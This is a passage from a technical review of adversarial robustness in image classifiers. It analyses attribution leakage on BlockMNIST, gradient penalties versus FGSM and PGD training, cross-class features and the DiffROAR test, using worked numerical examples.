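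The different measures could account for much of what is left. A network can have both a clean map and a substantial leakage score. Suppose the lines of the null pattern cover 150 pixels with equal attribution. Scores of 3.657 and 2.313 then correspond to about 0.30 and 0.19 per pixel. If the digit's pixels have attributions of 1 or more, the null pattern will look dark beside them in either network, and almost none of its pixels will be among the top few percent. Yang and colleagues don't report the attributions on the digit, so their scores can't be converted into the 2021 measure.

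Because the score depends on scale, some of the drop from 3.657 to 2.313 may reflect smaller gradients everywhere, with the null block still receiving a similar share. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) compared ordinary and robust classifiers of photographs and found much smaller loss gradients in the robust ones, whether they were trained adversarially or with a penalty on the gradient's size.

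But the same paper also makes the input-gradient result more puzzling. A penalty that shrinks gradients should lower an unscaled score almost automatically, but on the MLP it lowered the score by only 5%. Perhaps the score involves outputs that the penalty doesn't restrain, or the gradients are small at real images and larger along the path from the black baseline. The two kinds of robust classifier also had similar-looking gradient maps, but on BlockMNIST the score was a third lower after PGD training than with the input-gradient penalty. Similar-looking maps of photographs are therefore weak evidence that two training methods reduce leakage equally well.

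### Tests by other researchers

An experiment in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) avoids the problem of scale and supports the 2021 finding. It used a version of MNIST, inspired by BlockMNIST, in which each image contains a digit and a distractor letter "A". The researchers added noise to only the digit or only the letter, measured how well each network withstood it, and took the ratio of the two results. The ordinary ResNet18 was more robust to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger in the adversarially trained ResNet18.

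This ratio can't improve just because a network has become less sensitive to everything, so adversarial training seems to have reduced the response to the distractor in particular. But random noise is a weaker test than a search for the most harmful change, and the result doesn't show how a network trained with an input-gradient penalty would do.

Few studies have directly repeated the 2024 comparison. The 2026 paper by Yang and colleagues, which shares three of its four authors with the earlier one, repeats only the ordinary and IG-SUM measurements and includes neither adversarially trained networks nor robust accuracies. No independent group appears to have measured leakage scores and robust accuracy on the same BlockMNIST networks since the 2024 comparison. The most useful new experiment would train networks with PGD at several L2 budgets from 0.3 to 4, train a counterpart to each with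 the input-gradient penalty until it reached the same robust accuracy, and compare leakage within each pair.

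## Why resisting attacks on one class's output can miss other classes' features

Yang and colleagues found in their BlockMNIST experiments that the input-gradient penalty made networks more robust but barely changed their leakage scores. They attribute this to the logits of the other classes, which the penalty does not constrain. They argue this by treating a classifier's logits as a model of which images are likely.

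### From logits to densities

A probability density gives likelier images higher values and adds up to 1 over all possible images. Exponentiated logits are always positive, so dividing them by a suitable constant $Z$ gives a joint density over images and classes:

$$p(x,i) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{Z}$$

Here $Z$ is the sum of the exponentiated logits over all classes and all possible images. Nobody can compute it for real images, but the argument only needs $Z$ to be the same for every class. Yang and colleagues write $Z$ as a sum over one class's logit, which would give each class its own constant. In *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) use a single shared constant and point out that a model with separate unknown constants can't supply class probabilities.

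Adding up the joint density over the classes gives the marginal density, which describes how likely an image is whatever its class:

$$p(x) = \frac{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}{Z}$$

Dividing the joint density by the marginal density cancels $Z$ and leaves the softmax probability $p_i(x)$, so this interpretation agrees with the classifier's ordinary output.

Suppose there are only two possible images, A and B, and two classes. The exponentiated logits are 6 and 2 for A, and 1 and 1 for B, so their sum, $Z$, is 10. Image A then has a marginal probability of 0.8, and given A, the first class has a probability of 75%. Doubling both of A's values raises its marginal probability to 16/18, or about 0.89, but leaves the 75% unchanged. Grathwohl and colleagues call this an extra degree of freedom in the logits. Ordinary training doesn't constrain it, so the marginal density is never fitted to the data.

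Taking logarithms turns $Z$ into a separate term that doesn't vary with the image, so it vanishes from the gradients. The density of images within class $i$ is $p(x \mid i) = p(x,i)/p(i)$, and $p(i)$ doesn't vary with the image either. This gives

$$\nabla_x \log p(x \mid i) = \nabla_x f_i(x), \qquad \nabla_x \log p(x) = \sum_j p_j(x)\,\nabla_x f_j(x)$$

The gradient of the logit for 3 shows which small changes would make the image a more typical 3, as the network models it, but not which changes would make it a more typical 7. The marginal gradient is the average of all the logits' gradients, weighted by the classes' probabilities.

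### The blind spot

Yang and colleagues call a feature non-robust if its contribution to the logits fluctuates from image to image. Fluctuating logits have large gradients, so penalizing gradients should discourage the classifier from relying on such features. But the input-gradient penalty acts on $\nabla_x f_i$ only for the labelled class $i$, which they argue causes "unintentional blindness" to non-robust features that affect the other classes.

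A network with three classes and four features shows what they mean:

$$f_1 = 3a, \qquad f_2 = 3b + 2n, \qquad f_3 = 3c - 2n$$

The features $a$, $b$ and $c$ each indicate one class, and $n$ is a null feature, unrelated to the class. In an image of class 1, $a$ is 1 and $b$ and $c$ are 0. The gradient of $f_1$ has no component for $n$, so penalizing that gradient does not reduce the model's use of $n$. Yet raising $n$ from 0 to 1 changes the logits from 3, 0 and 0 to 3, 2 and −2, which lowers the probability of class 1 from 91% to 73%.

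The network is also fairly robust. To make class 2 win, an L-infinity attacker has to lower $a$ and raise $b$ and $n$ by 0.375 each. Without the null feature, the attacker would need changes of 0.5. So the leak reduces the network's L-infinity limit by a quarter, but the network still withstands any attack smaller than 0.375.

Now suppose the null pattern sets $n$ to 1. Integrated gradients with a black baseline would attribute 0 to $n$ for the first logit, 2 for the second and −2 for the third. The leakage score would be 0 or 2, depending on which logit one measures.

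### The marginal gradient can miss the same feature

To fix this, Yang and colleagues penalize the marginal gradient, since it includes every class. In the example, its component for $n$ is $2(p_2 - p_3)$. When classes 2 and 3 are equally likely, their responses cancel, so the marginal gradient also has no component for $n$. The table compares the gradients on an image of class 1.

| Gradient of | For $a$, at $n=0$ | For $n$, at $n=0$ | For $a$, at $n=1$ | For $n$, at $n=1$ |
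|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of class 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Logit of class 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Logit of class 3 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Log marginal density | 2.73 | 0 | 2.18 | 0.53 |
| Loss | −0.27 | 0 | −0.82 | 0.53 |

Even at $n=1$, where the marginal gradient detects the null feature, it is about four times as large for $a$, the feature the network needs. Penalizing this gradient would mainly suppress the useful feature.

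The cancellation at $n=0$ depends on an exact tie, but confidence has a similar effect without one. Combining the formula for the marginal gradient with that for the loss gradient gives

$$\nabla_x \log p(x) = \nabla_x f_y(x) + \nabla_x \ell(x,y)$$

The marginal gradient differs from the labelled logit's gradient by the loss gradient. Srinivas and Fleuret note that the loss gradient is close to zero on images that a network classifies confidently, so the two penalties are nearly the same there. If the logit of class 1 were 10 instead of 3, the marginal gradient's component for $n$ at $n=1$ would fall from 0.53 to about 0.0007. A network that is nearly certain of most of its training images would get almost no extra protection from the marginal-density penalty.

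How much this matters depends on how confident the networks were during training, which Yang and colleagues don't report. Networks trained with a gradient penalty may well be less confident than ordinary ones. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Ross and Doshi-Velez, 2017) found that networks trained with a penalty of this kind tended to assign higher probabilities to the classes they did not predict than the other networks tested did. Lower confidence would leave the two penalties more room to differ.

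A network can also have a flat marginal density and still be easy to fool. In *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models*, Mirza, Briglia and colleagues attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier in several ways and computed the marginal densities implied by its logits. PGD produced images with far higher densities than clean images. But the densities of images produced by the Carlini–Wagner attack, which works on the gap between logits, overlapped completely with those of clean images. An attacker can evidently exploit responses that barely affect the marginal density, and a penalty on that density's gradient may miss them too.

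### Every class gets its turn

A more basic objection is that the labelled class changes from image to image. The input-gradient penalty acts on $f_2$, whose response to $n$ is 2, on images of class 2, and on $f_3$, whose response is −2, on images of class 3. The logits in the example are weighted sums, so their gradients are the same on every image, and reducing $f_2$'s response to $n$ on images of class 2 also reduces it on images of class 1. Over a whole dataset, the penalty would therefore push the network to ignore $n$ on every image.

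The blind spot can persist only if a logit responds to the null feature on other classes' images but not on images of its own class. Changing the second logit to $f_2 = 3b + 2n(1-b)$ meets this condition. On class 2 images, $b$ is 1, so $f_2$ doesn't respond to $n$. On class 1 images, $b$ is 0 and $f_2$ responds to $n$ with coefficient 2, but the penalty there acts on $f_1$, so it misses this response.

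A network trained on BlockMNIST could plausibly behave this way. Suppose its logit for 7 uses the stronger of two readings, one from each block. In an image of a 7, the reading from the digit is much stronger, so faint strokes in the null block don't change the logit. In an image of a 3, both readings are weak, so faint strokes of a 7 in the null block could raise the logit. The penalty on images of 7s would not discourage this. Nobody has measured how often trained networks behave this way.

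Srinivas and Fleuret have some evidence that penalizing the size of a network's gradients affects a class's logit beyond that class's own images. They trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, then started from random inputs and changed the pixels to raise the logit of a chosen class. A separately trained classifier recognized the chosen class in 59.47% of the resulting images from an ordinary network and 80.07% of those from a network trained with the penalty. The random inputs belonged to no class, so the penalty must have changed how the logits behave away from the training images. They didn't test how the logit for one class responds to images of another, which is where the blind spot would be.

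### Which gradient the penalty uses

Yang and colleagues define the input-gradient penalty as the size of the labelled logit's gradient and credit it to Ross and Doshi-Velez, among others. But Ross and Doshi-Velez penalized the gradient of the cross-entropy loss:

$$\ell(x,y) + \lambda\,\|\nabla_x \ell(x,y)\|_2^2$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. They mention penalties on logits only as an alternative to explore in future. The difference matters because the loss involves every class. One can write its gradient as

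$$\nabla_x \ell = (1-p_y)\Big[\sum_{j\neq y} q_j\,\nabla_x f_j \;-\; \nabla_x f_y\Big], \qquad q_j = \frac{p_j}{1-p_y}$$

The weights $q_j$ add up to 1, so the other classes together have the same weight inside the brackets as the labelled class, however confident the network is. In the three-class example, the loss gradient and the marginal gradient have the same component for $n$, but the loss gradient has a much smaller component for $a$. A penalty on the loss gradient therefore penalizes the null feature more, relative to the useful feature, than the marginal-density penalty does.

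The loss-gradient penalty misses $n$ when classes 2 and 3 tie, and the factor $1-p_y$ weakens it on images that the network classifies correctly with high confidence. But neither weakness comes from considering only one class, so the one-class explanation would not apply to Yang and colleagues' networks if they were trained with Ross and Doshi-Velez's penalty. Yang and colleagues' formula suggests that they used the labelled logit, in which case their results are weak evidence about the original method.

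Ross and Doshi-Velez also tried a gradient penalty that treats all classes alike. It replaces the correct label in the loss with an even spread over all classes, then penalizes the gradient of that loss. On street-view house numbers, this gave slightly lower accuracy under FGSM than the ordinary loss-gradient penalty and sometimes destabilized training. They did not measure its effect on leakage.

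### FGSM and PGD

Yang and colleagues apply their explanation to adversarial training, where FGSM left most of the leakage and PGD removed much more. They describe FGSM as adding $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x f_i)$ to the image, and conclude that training on such images resembles the input-gradient penalty and misses the same features. They think PGD depends less on the labelled class because it starts from a random point and searches over many steps.

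FGSM follows the gradient of the loss, as does each step of PGD, so this description doesn't match the standard attack. Adding the sign of the labelled logit's gradient would raise that logit and so tend to help the network. Training against a small FGSM attack resembles penalizing the loss gradient, which includes all the classes. Mirza and colleagues split the loss into two terms, one from the joint density and one from the marginal density. Every step that raises the loss therefore contains the marginal gradient, whether the attack takes one step or twenty.

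A random start can still make a difference, as the three-class example shows. At $n=0$, classes 2 and 3 tie, so the loss gradient with respect to $n$ is zero and FGSM leaves $n$ unchanged. With a budget of 0.4, FGSM lowers $a$ to 0.6 and raises $b$ and $c$ to 0.4. The logits become 1.8, 1.2 and 1.2, so the network still classifies the image correctly. Training on this image can't reduce the response to $n$, because $n$ is zero in it. A random start almost always breaks the tie, and PGD can then push $n$ to 0.4 as well. The logits become 1.8, 2.0 and 0.4, so the network predicts class 2, and training on that image would penalize the response to $n$.

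Yang and colleagues are right that PGD finds what FGSM misses in this case, but the reason is that the responses of two rival classes cancel at the clean image. Exact cancellation is rare in real networks, and because FGSM keeps only the gradient's sign, even a tiny imbalance between the rivals would make it change $n$ by the full budget. Cancellation is therefore unlikely to explain most of the difference between FGSM and PGD training.

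A simpler candidate is "catastrophic overfitting", a sudden form of the overfitting to FGSM that Mądry and colleagues observed. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) describes it as a rapid drop in a network's robustness to PGD, to about 0%. Starting FGSM from a random point and lengthening its step can prevent this at moderate budgets. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a CIFAR-10 recipe with FGSM that collapsed in one of three runs that differed only in their random seed.

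Yang and colleagues' FGSM-trained network had 0% accuracy under L-infinity PGD, as expected after such a collapse. In *Understanding Adversarial Training with Energy-based Models*, Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2025) tracked the difference in log marginal density between each training image and its attacked version, and found that it rose sharply when the collapse began. An FGSM-trained network could therefore have a steep marginal density because its training failed, even though the attack takes all the classes into account.

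Saving copies of a network throughout FGSM training would help separate the two explanations. If leakage jumps when robustness to PGD collapses, the collapse is the likely cause, since the attack covers the same classes before and after. If leakage is equally high before the collapse, something about single-step attacks must be the cause. Training with PGD from the clean image instead of a random point would show whether the random start matters.

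### How much the explanation accounts for

If the one-class explanation is right, the marginal-density penalty should reduce leakage more than the input-gradient penalty, and it did on all three network designs. But the marginal-density penalty can also lower the leakage score by changing a part that all the logits share, so the same result would appear even if resisting attacks on one class's output didn't miss other classes' features.

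The explanation also works only if the leakage score includes other classes' logits, because a score based only on the labelled class's logit couldn't detect the responses that the blind spot allows. Yang and colleagues don't specify which classes' logits the score uses.

Leakage can arise without this blind spot. Shah and colleagues' maps showed leakage in the predicted class's own logit, in ordinary networks with only two classes. At most, the blind spot explains why some leakage remains despite a particular penalty.

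The easiest test is to take networks already trained with the input-gradient penalty and compute the gradient of each of the ten logits on the null block. If Yang and colleagues are right, the labelled class's gradient should be small there and some of the others large. If the labelled class's gradient is also large, the penalty failed even to make that gradient small, as it was supposed to.

A fuller test would train the same network with different penalties. Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, sets out several of the options in a common mathematical form, including penalties on the loss gradient, on the gradient of one output, and on the gradients of all outputs together:

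$$\sum_{j=1}^{C} \|\nabla_x f_j(x)\|_2^2$$

In the three-class example, this last penalty registers $n$ on every image, because squaring stops the responses of 2 and −2 from cancelling. It requires a separate gradient computation for each of the $C$ classes, though Etmann gives a method that saves up to a third of the computation for networks with activations such as ReLU. The amount of computation would be manageable for ten digits.

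Researchers could add the marginal-density penalty as a fourth option and adjust the strength of each penalty until the networks had similar clean and robust accuracy. They would then measure how the null block changes the differences between logits. If the one-class explanation is right, the network trained with the labelled-logit penalty should leak much more than the one trained with the all-logit penalty, mostly in the other classes' logits. If the two networks leak about equally, the penalty's restriction to one class isn't the problem.

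A two-class version would provide a further check. A network can separate zeros from ones with a single output that is positive for one digit and negative for the other. Any response that favours either digit then appears in that output, so a penalty on the output's gradient covers both classes. If the network still leaked after training with this penalty, the leakage could not be due to a missed class.

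## Features that several classes share

The argument about blind spots treats a class's response to another class's features as a fault, but often it is not. Suppose a network separates horses from deer by a mane, $m$, and antlers, $a$:

$$f_{\text{horse}} = 3m - a, \qquad f_{\text{deer}} = 3a - m$$

Antlers correctly lower the horse logit because they are evidence against a horse. Adding $m + a$ to both logits, $3m - a$ for the horse and $3a - m$ for its rival, gives $4m$ and $4a$. Neither logit now responds to the other class's feature, yet the probabilities are the same. So a fall in one logit when rival evidence appears may be equivalent to a rise in the rival's logit. Yang and colleagues allow for this in their definition of a robust feature, which requires a consistent contribution but not a positive one.

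Evidence that raises one class's logit normally lowers the others. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) describes how, late in ordinary training, the classes' weight vectors spread out evenly into a shape called a simplex. With ten classes in this arrangement, evidence that raises one logit by 9 lowers each of the others by 1.

Some features raise the logits of several classes at once. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, call these cross-class features. Their example is wheels, which cars and trucks share. A classifier can't use wheels to distinguish a car from a truck, but it can use them to help distinguish both from a bird.

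### How similar the classes' attributions are

The last layer of a classifier computes each logit as a weighted sum of $n$ features, $g_1$ to $g_n$. Wei and colleagues list what each feature contributes to the logit of class $i$ and compare the lists of two classes by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$A_i(x) = \big(g_1(x)W_{i1},\,\dots,\,g_n(x)W_{in}\big), \qquad C_{ij} = \frac{A_i \cdot A_j}{\|A_i\|_2\,\|A_j\|_2}$$

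For each class, they average the lists over attacked test images of that class, so that the comparison covers features that still contribute under attack. Suppose wheels, roof and cargo bed contribute 2, 1 and 0 to the car logit on car images, and 2, 0 and 1 to the truck logit on truck images. The similarity between the two classes is then 0.8. If wheels instead contribute 0.5 to each logit, the roof contributes 2 to the car logit, and the cargo bed contributes 2 to the truck logit, the similarity is 0.06.

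The class attribution similarity (CAS) is the sum of the positive similarities over all ordered pairs of different classes. Ten classes make 90 such pairs, so CAS can be at most 90.

Wei and colleagues tracked CAS over 200 epochs of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, using an 18-layer ResNet and L-infinity attacks. Such training usually leads to robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images peaks and then declines while it keeps rising on training images. In their main run, robust accuracy on test images peaked at epoch 108. The table gives CAS, with robust accuracy in brackets.

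| Epoch | Training budget 8/255 | Training budget 12/255 | Training budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.7 (36.9%) | 15.6 (29.8%) | 14.4 (23.8%) |
| Most robust | 25.6 (47.8%) | 18.9 (38.7%) | 17.5 (31.3%) |
| Last | 9.0 (42.5%) | 8.7 (34.1%) | 8.4 (28.1%) |

At a budget of 8/255, the average similarity per pair fell from 0.28 at the peak to 0.10 at the end of training. At 2/255, where robust overfitting is mild, it hardly changed. Wei and colleagues found the same decline on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with L2 attacks at a budget of 128/255, and in DeiT-Ti, a small vision transformer. In single-step adversarial training, CAS dropped to 2.1 after catastrophic overfitting.

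Wei and colleagues propose that cross-class features and features exclusive to one class both lower the loss early in training. Later, they suggest, wheels in a picture of a car keep the truck logit high, so the network can reduce its training loss further only by relying less on wheels. It then can't draw on them to classify attacked test images. Heatmaps of one car fit this account. The most robust network responded to the whole car, including a wheel, while the final network responded only to the roof and misclassified the attacked image. The researchers see similar patterns in many of their other examples, but acknowledge that some images show no pattern as clear.

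The evidence is correlational, because nobody changed a network's use of cross-class features and then measured its robustness. CAS is also a poor guide to robustness over the full course of training. At 8/255, the network's CAS was almost twice as high at epoch 10 as at the end, but its robust accuracy was 5.6 points lower. Ordinary networks had low CAS throughout, but Wei and colleagues measured them on clean images, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those of adversarially trained networks.

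Older evidence is mixed. *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models* (2021) reports that the class weights of robust networks cluster according to the class hierarchy, which is expected if related classes share features. But *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (2020) found that making neurons respond more alike to different classes left two ResNets more vulnerable to gradient-based attacks. A neuron that responds to many classes may have learned a feature they share, or it may mix unrelated features.

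### A model with three classes

Wei and colleagues support their account with a linear model of three classes and six features. Each class has one exclusive feature, $x_{E,i}$, and each pair of classes shares one. The feature $x_{C,i}$ belongs to the two classes other than $i$. A feature that belongs to the image's class is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the others are zero. By symmetry, the model needs only two weights, $w_1$ for exclusive features and $w_2$ for shared ones:

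$$f_1 = w_1 x_{E,1} + w_2\,(x_{C,2} + x_{C,3})$$

The other logits follow the same pattern. On an image of class 1, the lead over class 2 is

$$f_1 - f_2 = w_1\,(x_{E,1} - x_{E,2}) + w_2\,(x_{C,2} - x_{C,1})$$

The feature that classes 1 and 2 share, $x_{C,3}$, has cancelled out. The feature $x_{C,2}$, which class 1 shares with class 3, helps distinguish class 1 from class 2.

An L-infinity attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ can reduce each bracket by $2\varepsilon$. The probability that class 1 still beats class 2 is

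$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w_1 + w_2}{\sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2}}\cdot\frac{\mu - 2\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. (The printed proof doubles the noise variance, which doesn't affect the conclusion.) As $w_2$ rises from 0 to $w_1$, the first fraction rises from 1 to $\sqrt{2}$, because two independent pieces of noisy evidence are better than one. This is Theorem 2, and it requires that $w_1$ is positive, that $w_2$ lies between 0 and $w_1$, and that $\varepsilon$ is below $\mu/2$.

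Theorem 1 describes what adversarial training does in this model. Training keeps $w_1$ positive at every budget below $\mu/2$, but it sets $w_2$ to zero once the budget exceeds

$$\varepsilon_0 = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\mu - \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}\Big)$$

Together, the theorems seem to show that training with a large budget discards features that would have made the network more robust. But Theorem 2 considers one rival at a time, and a correct classification requires beating both. With $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the threshold $\varepsilon_0$ is about 0.36, and the probabilities under attack are:

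| Budget | Weight on shared features | Beats one given rival | Beats both rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $w_2 = 0$ | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.25 | $w_2 = w_1$ | 92.1% | 86.6% |
| 0.4 | $w_2 = 0$ | 65.5% | 65.5% |
| 0.4 | $w_2 = w_1$ | 71.4% | 57.4% |

At the larger budget, the shared features help against each rival separately but lower the robust accuracy. Class 1 needs a different shared feature against each rival, and the weaker of the two determines whether it beats both. Adding a little weight on shared features raises the probability of beating both rivals when the budget is below $\varepsilon_0$ and lowers it when the budget is above $\varepsilon_0$, which is also the budget at which training drops these features. The model therefore shows that cross-class features can improve robustness at moderate budgets, but not that training discards features it should have kept. It also can't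 show overfitting, because it is trained on the full distribution of images instead of a limited sample.

### Soft labels

A hard label gives the correct class a probability of 100%, while a soft label spreads some of that probability over other classes. In knowledge distillation, the soft labels come from another network, called the teacher.

Suppose the logits for car, truck and bird on a picture of a car are 4, 2 and 0, so that the probabilities are about 87%, 12% and 2%. Under a hard label, the network can lower its loss by widening the gap between car and truck. Wheels don't contribute to that gap because both classes have them, so training shifts weight from wheels to the roof and the cargo bed. If the soft label is 87% car, 12% truck and 1% bird, the network's output almost matches it already, so training does little to reduce the weight on wheels. In Wei and colleagues' experiment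 with distillation, CAS differed little between the most robust epoch and the last epoch.

Their Theorem 3 shows the same effect in the three-class model. Moving a share $\beta$ of the label to the rival classes raises the budget at which training drops the shared features. With the numbers above and $\beta = 0.1$, the budget rises from 0.36 to 0.41. The theorem is weaker than it looks, because its simplified loss rewards any increase in the rivals' logits, even one caused by a feature that raises all the logits equally. Real cross-entropy with soft labels doesn't change when all the logits rise equally.

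Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, explain both robust overfitting and soft labels differently. They trained 60 ResNet-18 networks by six methods, and all 60 misclassified the same 5,217 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images under attack, even at each network's most robust epoch. In their account, a network that keeps training on these images memorizes the noise in them, and attackers can exploit what it has memorized. When Lee and Chung gave these images random labels, robust test accuracy declined in the same way as with the correct labels, which suggests that the network was memorizing the images rather than learning from their content.

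In a comparison of two teachers across five distillation methods, students of the teacher that was uncertain about the difficult images lost an average of 0.53 points of robust accuracy after their peak. Students of the confident teacher lost 7.23, although that teacher was itself more robust. This fits both accounts, because a confident teacher's labels are close to hard labels. Measuring CAS in networks trained without the difficult images could help distinguish the accounts. If CAS still fell while robust accuracy held up, the loss of cross-class features would not be the cause of robust overfitting.

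### Similar classes without a shared feature

High CAS doesn't prove that classes share an informative feature. If ten classes each have one exclusive feature that contributes 3 to that class's logit, CAS is 0. Adding a null feature that is present in every image and contributes 3 to every logit raises each pair's similarity to 0.5 and CAS to 45, but the probabilities stay the same. Wei and colleagues calculate CAS from the raw weights. Subtracting each feature's average weight across all classes first would remove this effect.

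Classes can also overlap because the network has too little room. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained small networks in which each input was evidence for only one class, but the hidden layer had fewer dimensions than there were classes. The weight vectors $w$ of different classes then had to overlap. To make class $k$ beat class $j$, the best L2 attack changes the evidence for any class $i$ in proportion to

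$$\big|\,w_i \cdot (w_k - w_j)\,\big|$$

PGD attacks matched this prediction closely, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97. Evidence for a third class could therefore change the network's decision between two others, even though it was irrelevant to that decision. This cross-class response is a fault that makes a network easier to attack.

The late fall in CAS may also have another cause. *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (2023) reports that classes spread into a simplex during adversarial training too, for both clean and attacked training images. This spreading could lower the similarity between classes even if the network still uses wheels. Neural collapse was much weaker with another robust training method that fitted the training data equally well, so one could check whether CAS also falls less with that method.

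### Telling a shared feature from leakage

The digits 3 and 8 have similar curves on the right. In a BlockMNIST image of a 3, those curves should raise the logits for both 3 and 8, because they rule out a 1 or a 7. The null pattern carries no information about the digit, so it should not affect the choice between digits.

Single logits can't separate these cases, but differences between logits narrow them down. Suppose three features each affect the logits for 3, 8 and 1 on an image of a 3:

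| Feature | Effect on the logits for 3, 8 and 1 | Lead of 3 over 8 | Lead of 3 over 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-hand curves | 2, 2, 0 | 0 | +2 |
| Null pattern that raises all logits | 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Null pattern that raises only the logit for 8 | 0, 2, 0 | −2 | 0 |

The second row is harmless because all the logits shift by the same amount. Comparing only the logits for 3 and 8 would make the useful curves look irrelevant, so the test has to cover every pair of classes.

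Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, turn this idea into an attribution method. They start from maps of a network's last convolutional layer whose values add up to each class's logit. Subtracting one class's map from another's removes anything all the classes' maps share. However, each point in that layer depends on a large part of the image, so a blank area over the null block doesn't prove that the null pixels had no effect. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) attributes the difference between two logits to concepts found inside the network, to show whether a concept supports one class, the other or both.

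Even a complete set of differences doesn't show whether a feature is informative. The first and third rows of the table both contain a nonzero lead, and one has to know the images to tell which one is a fault. Haufe and colleagues similarly point out that the same weights can combine independent evidence about the class in one dataset and cancel irrelevant noise in another, so one can't interpret weights without knowing how the features relate to each other in the data.

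Artificial datasets make it possible to know which classes share a feature. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) pastes objects into scenes and varies the share of scene classes that contain a given object. A dog that appears in three of ten classes is a cross-class feature, but it carries no information about the scene if it appears in all ten. If an adversarially trained network uses the dog only as evidence of the scene class, the dog's effect on the differences between logits should disappear as the share reaches 100%. Any remaining effect would mean that the network is responding to an uninformative feature.

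*FunnyBirds* (2023) allows a finer test. Its 50 artificial bird species each have a different combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail, but many share individual parts. The dataset records exactly which pixels belong to each part. Removing a beak should change a species' lead over another with a different beak, but have little effect on its lead over one with the same beak. Removing an uninformative background object should not change any lead.

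## Robustness and wrong features in natural photographs

Photographs come without a record of which pixels are informative, so researchers have to test a classifier's features indirectly. Adversarially trained models do better on some of these tests, but others suggest that adversarial training makes a model rely more on backgrounds.

### Retraining on selected pixels

Shah and colleagues assumed nothing about where the informative pixels lie. Their test, DiffROAR, builds on an older method called "remove and retrain" (ROAR) and has four steps:

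1. Train a network on the original images, ordinarily or adversarially.
2. For each image, compute the gradient of the predicted class's logit and rank the pixels by the gradient's size.
3. Make two masked copies of the training and test images. One copy keeps only the top $k$ percent of pixels and the other only the bottom $k$ percent, with all other pixels set to zero.
4. Train a new network of the same design on each copy and measure its test accuracy.

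The result is the difference between the two accuracies:

$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy}(\text{top } k) - \text{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k)$$

If the new networks score 70% on the top pixels and 60% on the bottom ones, DiffROAR is 10 points. A random ranking gives zero on average. A negative value means that the pixels with small gradients are more useful for predicting the class than those with large gradients. The new networks are trained on masked images, which were not in the original network's training data.

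Shah and colleagues ran the test on SVHN (house numbers), Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes), CIFAR-10, and ImageNet-10 (80,000 ImageNet photographs sorted into ten broad classes). They averaged each result over five runs.

| Dataset | Network | DiffROAR, ordinary training | DiffROAR, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | MLP | positive | positive, and clearly higher |
| Fashion MNIST | MLP | close to that of a random ranking | positive |
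| CIFAR-10 | ResNet50 | negative for $k$ below 40% | largely positive |
| ImageNet-10 | ResNet18 | negative for $k$ below 40% | largely positive |

The adversarially trained MLPs beat the ordinary one by roughly 10 to 30 points on SVHN when 10% of the pixels were kept. The advantage held for both L2 and L-infinity training, and also when the researchers ranked pixels by the loss gradient instead of a logit gradient.

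DiffROAR shows whether large gradients fall on pixels that predict the label, but not whether a classifier ought to use those pixels. Suppose a network's largest gradients on pictures of cows fall on the pasture. A new network trained on those pixels could recognize the cow pictures by their grass, and DiffROAR would be high. The new network might also use information that the original network ignored in those pixels. Shah and colleagues acknowledged that the test can't be conclusive without knowing which features are truly informative.

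The shape of the masks also depends on the class that the original network predicted, so a new network could learn to infer the class from which pixels were kept. This may favour adversarially trained networks, since their gradients tend to follow the outlines of objects.

### How spurious features differ from leakage

A spurious feature such as the pasture predicts the label in the training data, while the null block of BlockMNIST never does. This difference matters more once an attacker is involved. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, assume that spurious features $X_S$ add no information about the target $Y$ for anyone who knows the core features $X_C$, which truly determine it:

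$$Y \perp X_S \mid X_C$$

The pasture is redundant when the cow is clearly visible, but it becomes a valuable second source of evidence when an attacker distorts the cow. Adversarial training can therefore encourage a network to rely more on spurious features. It creates no such incentive to rely on the null pattern in BlockMNIST images, which is the same for every digit and so remains uninformative even when the digit is distorted.

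A classifier can rely on a spurious feature and show leakage on the same photograph. If branches often appear with birds in training and a branch raises the classifier's logit for "bird", the classifier is relying on a spurious feature. Leakage occurs if its logit for "boat" responds to faint traces of a hull among the leaves, although the photograph contains no boat.

### Why the norm of the attack matters

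Moayeri and colleagues studied a model that predicts a number from a weighted sum of features, with weights $\theta$. They proved that its expected squared error under the worst attack is

$$L_{p,\varepsilon}(\theta) = c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2 + \big(c_1\sigma_\theta + \varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2$$

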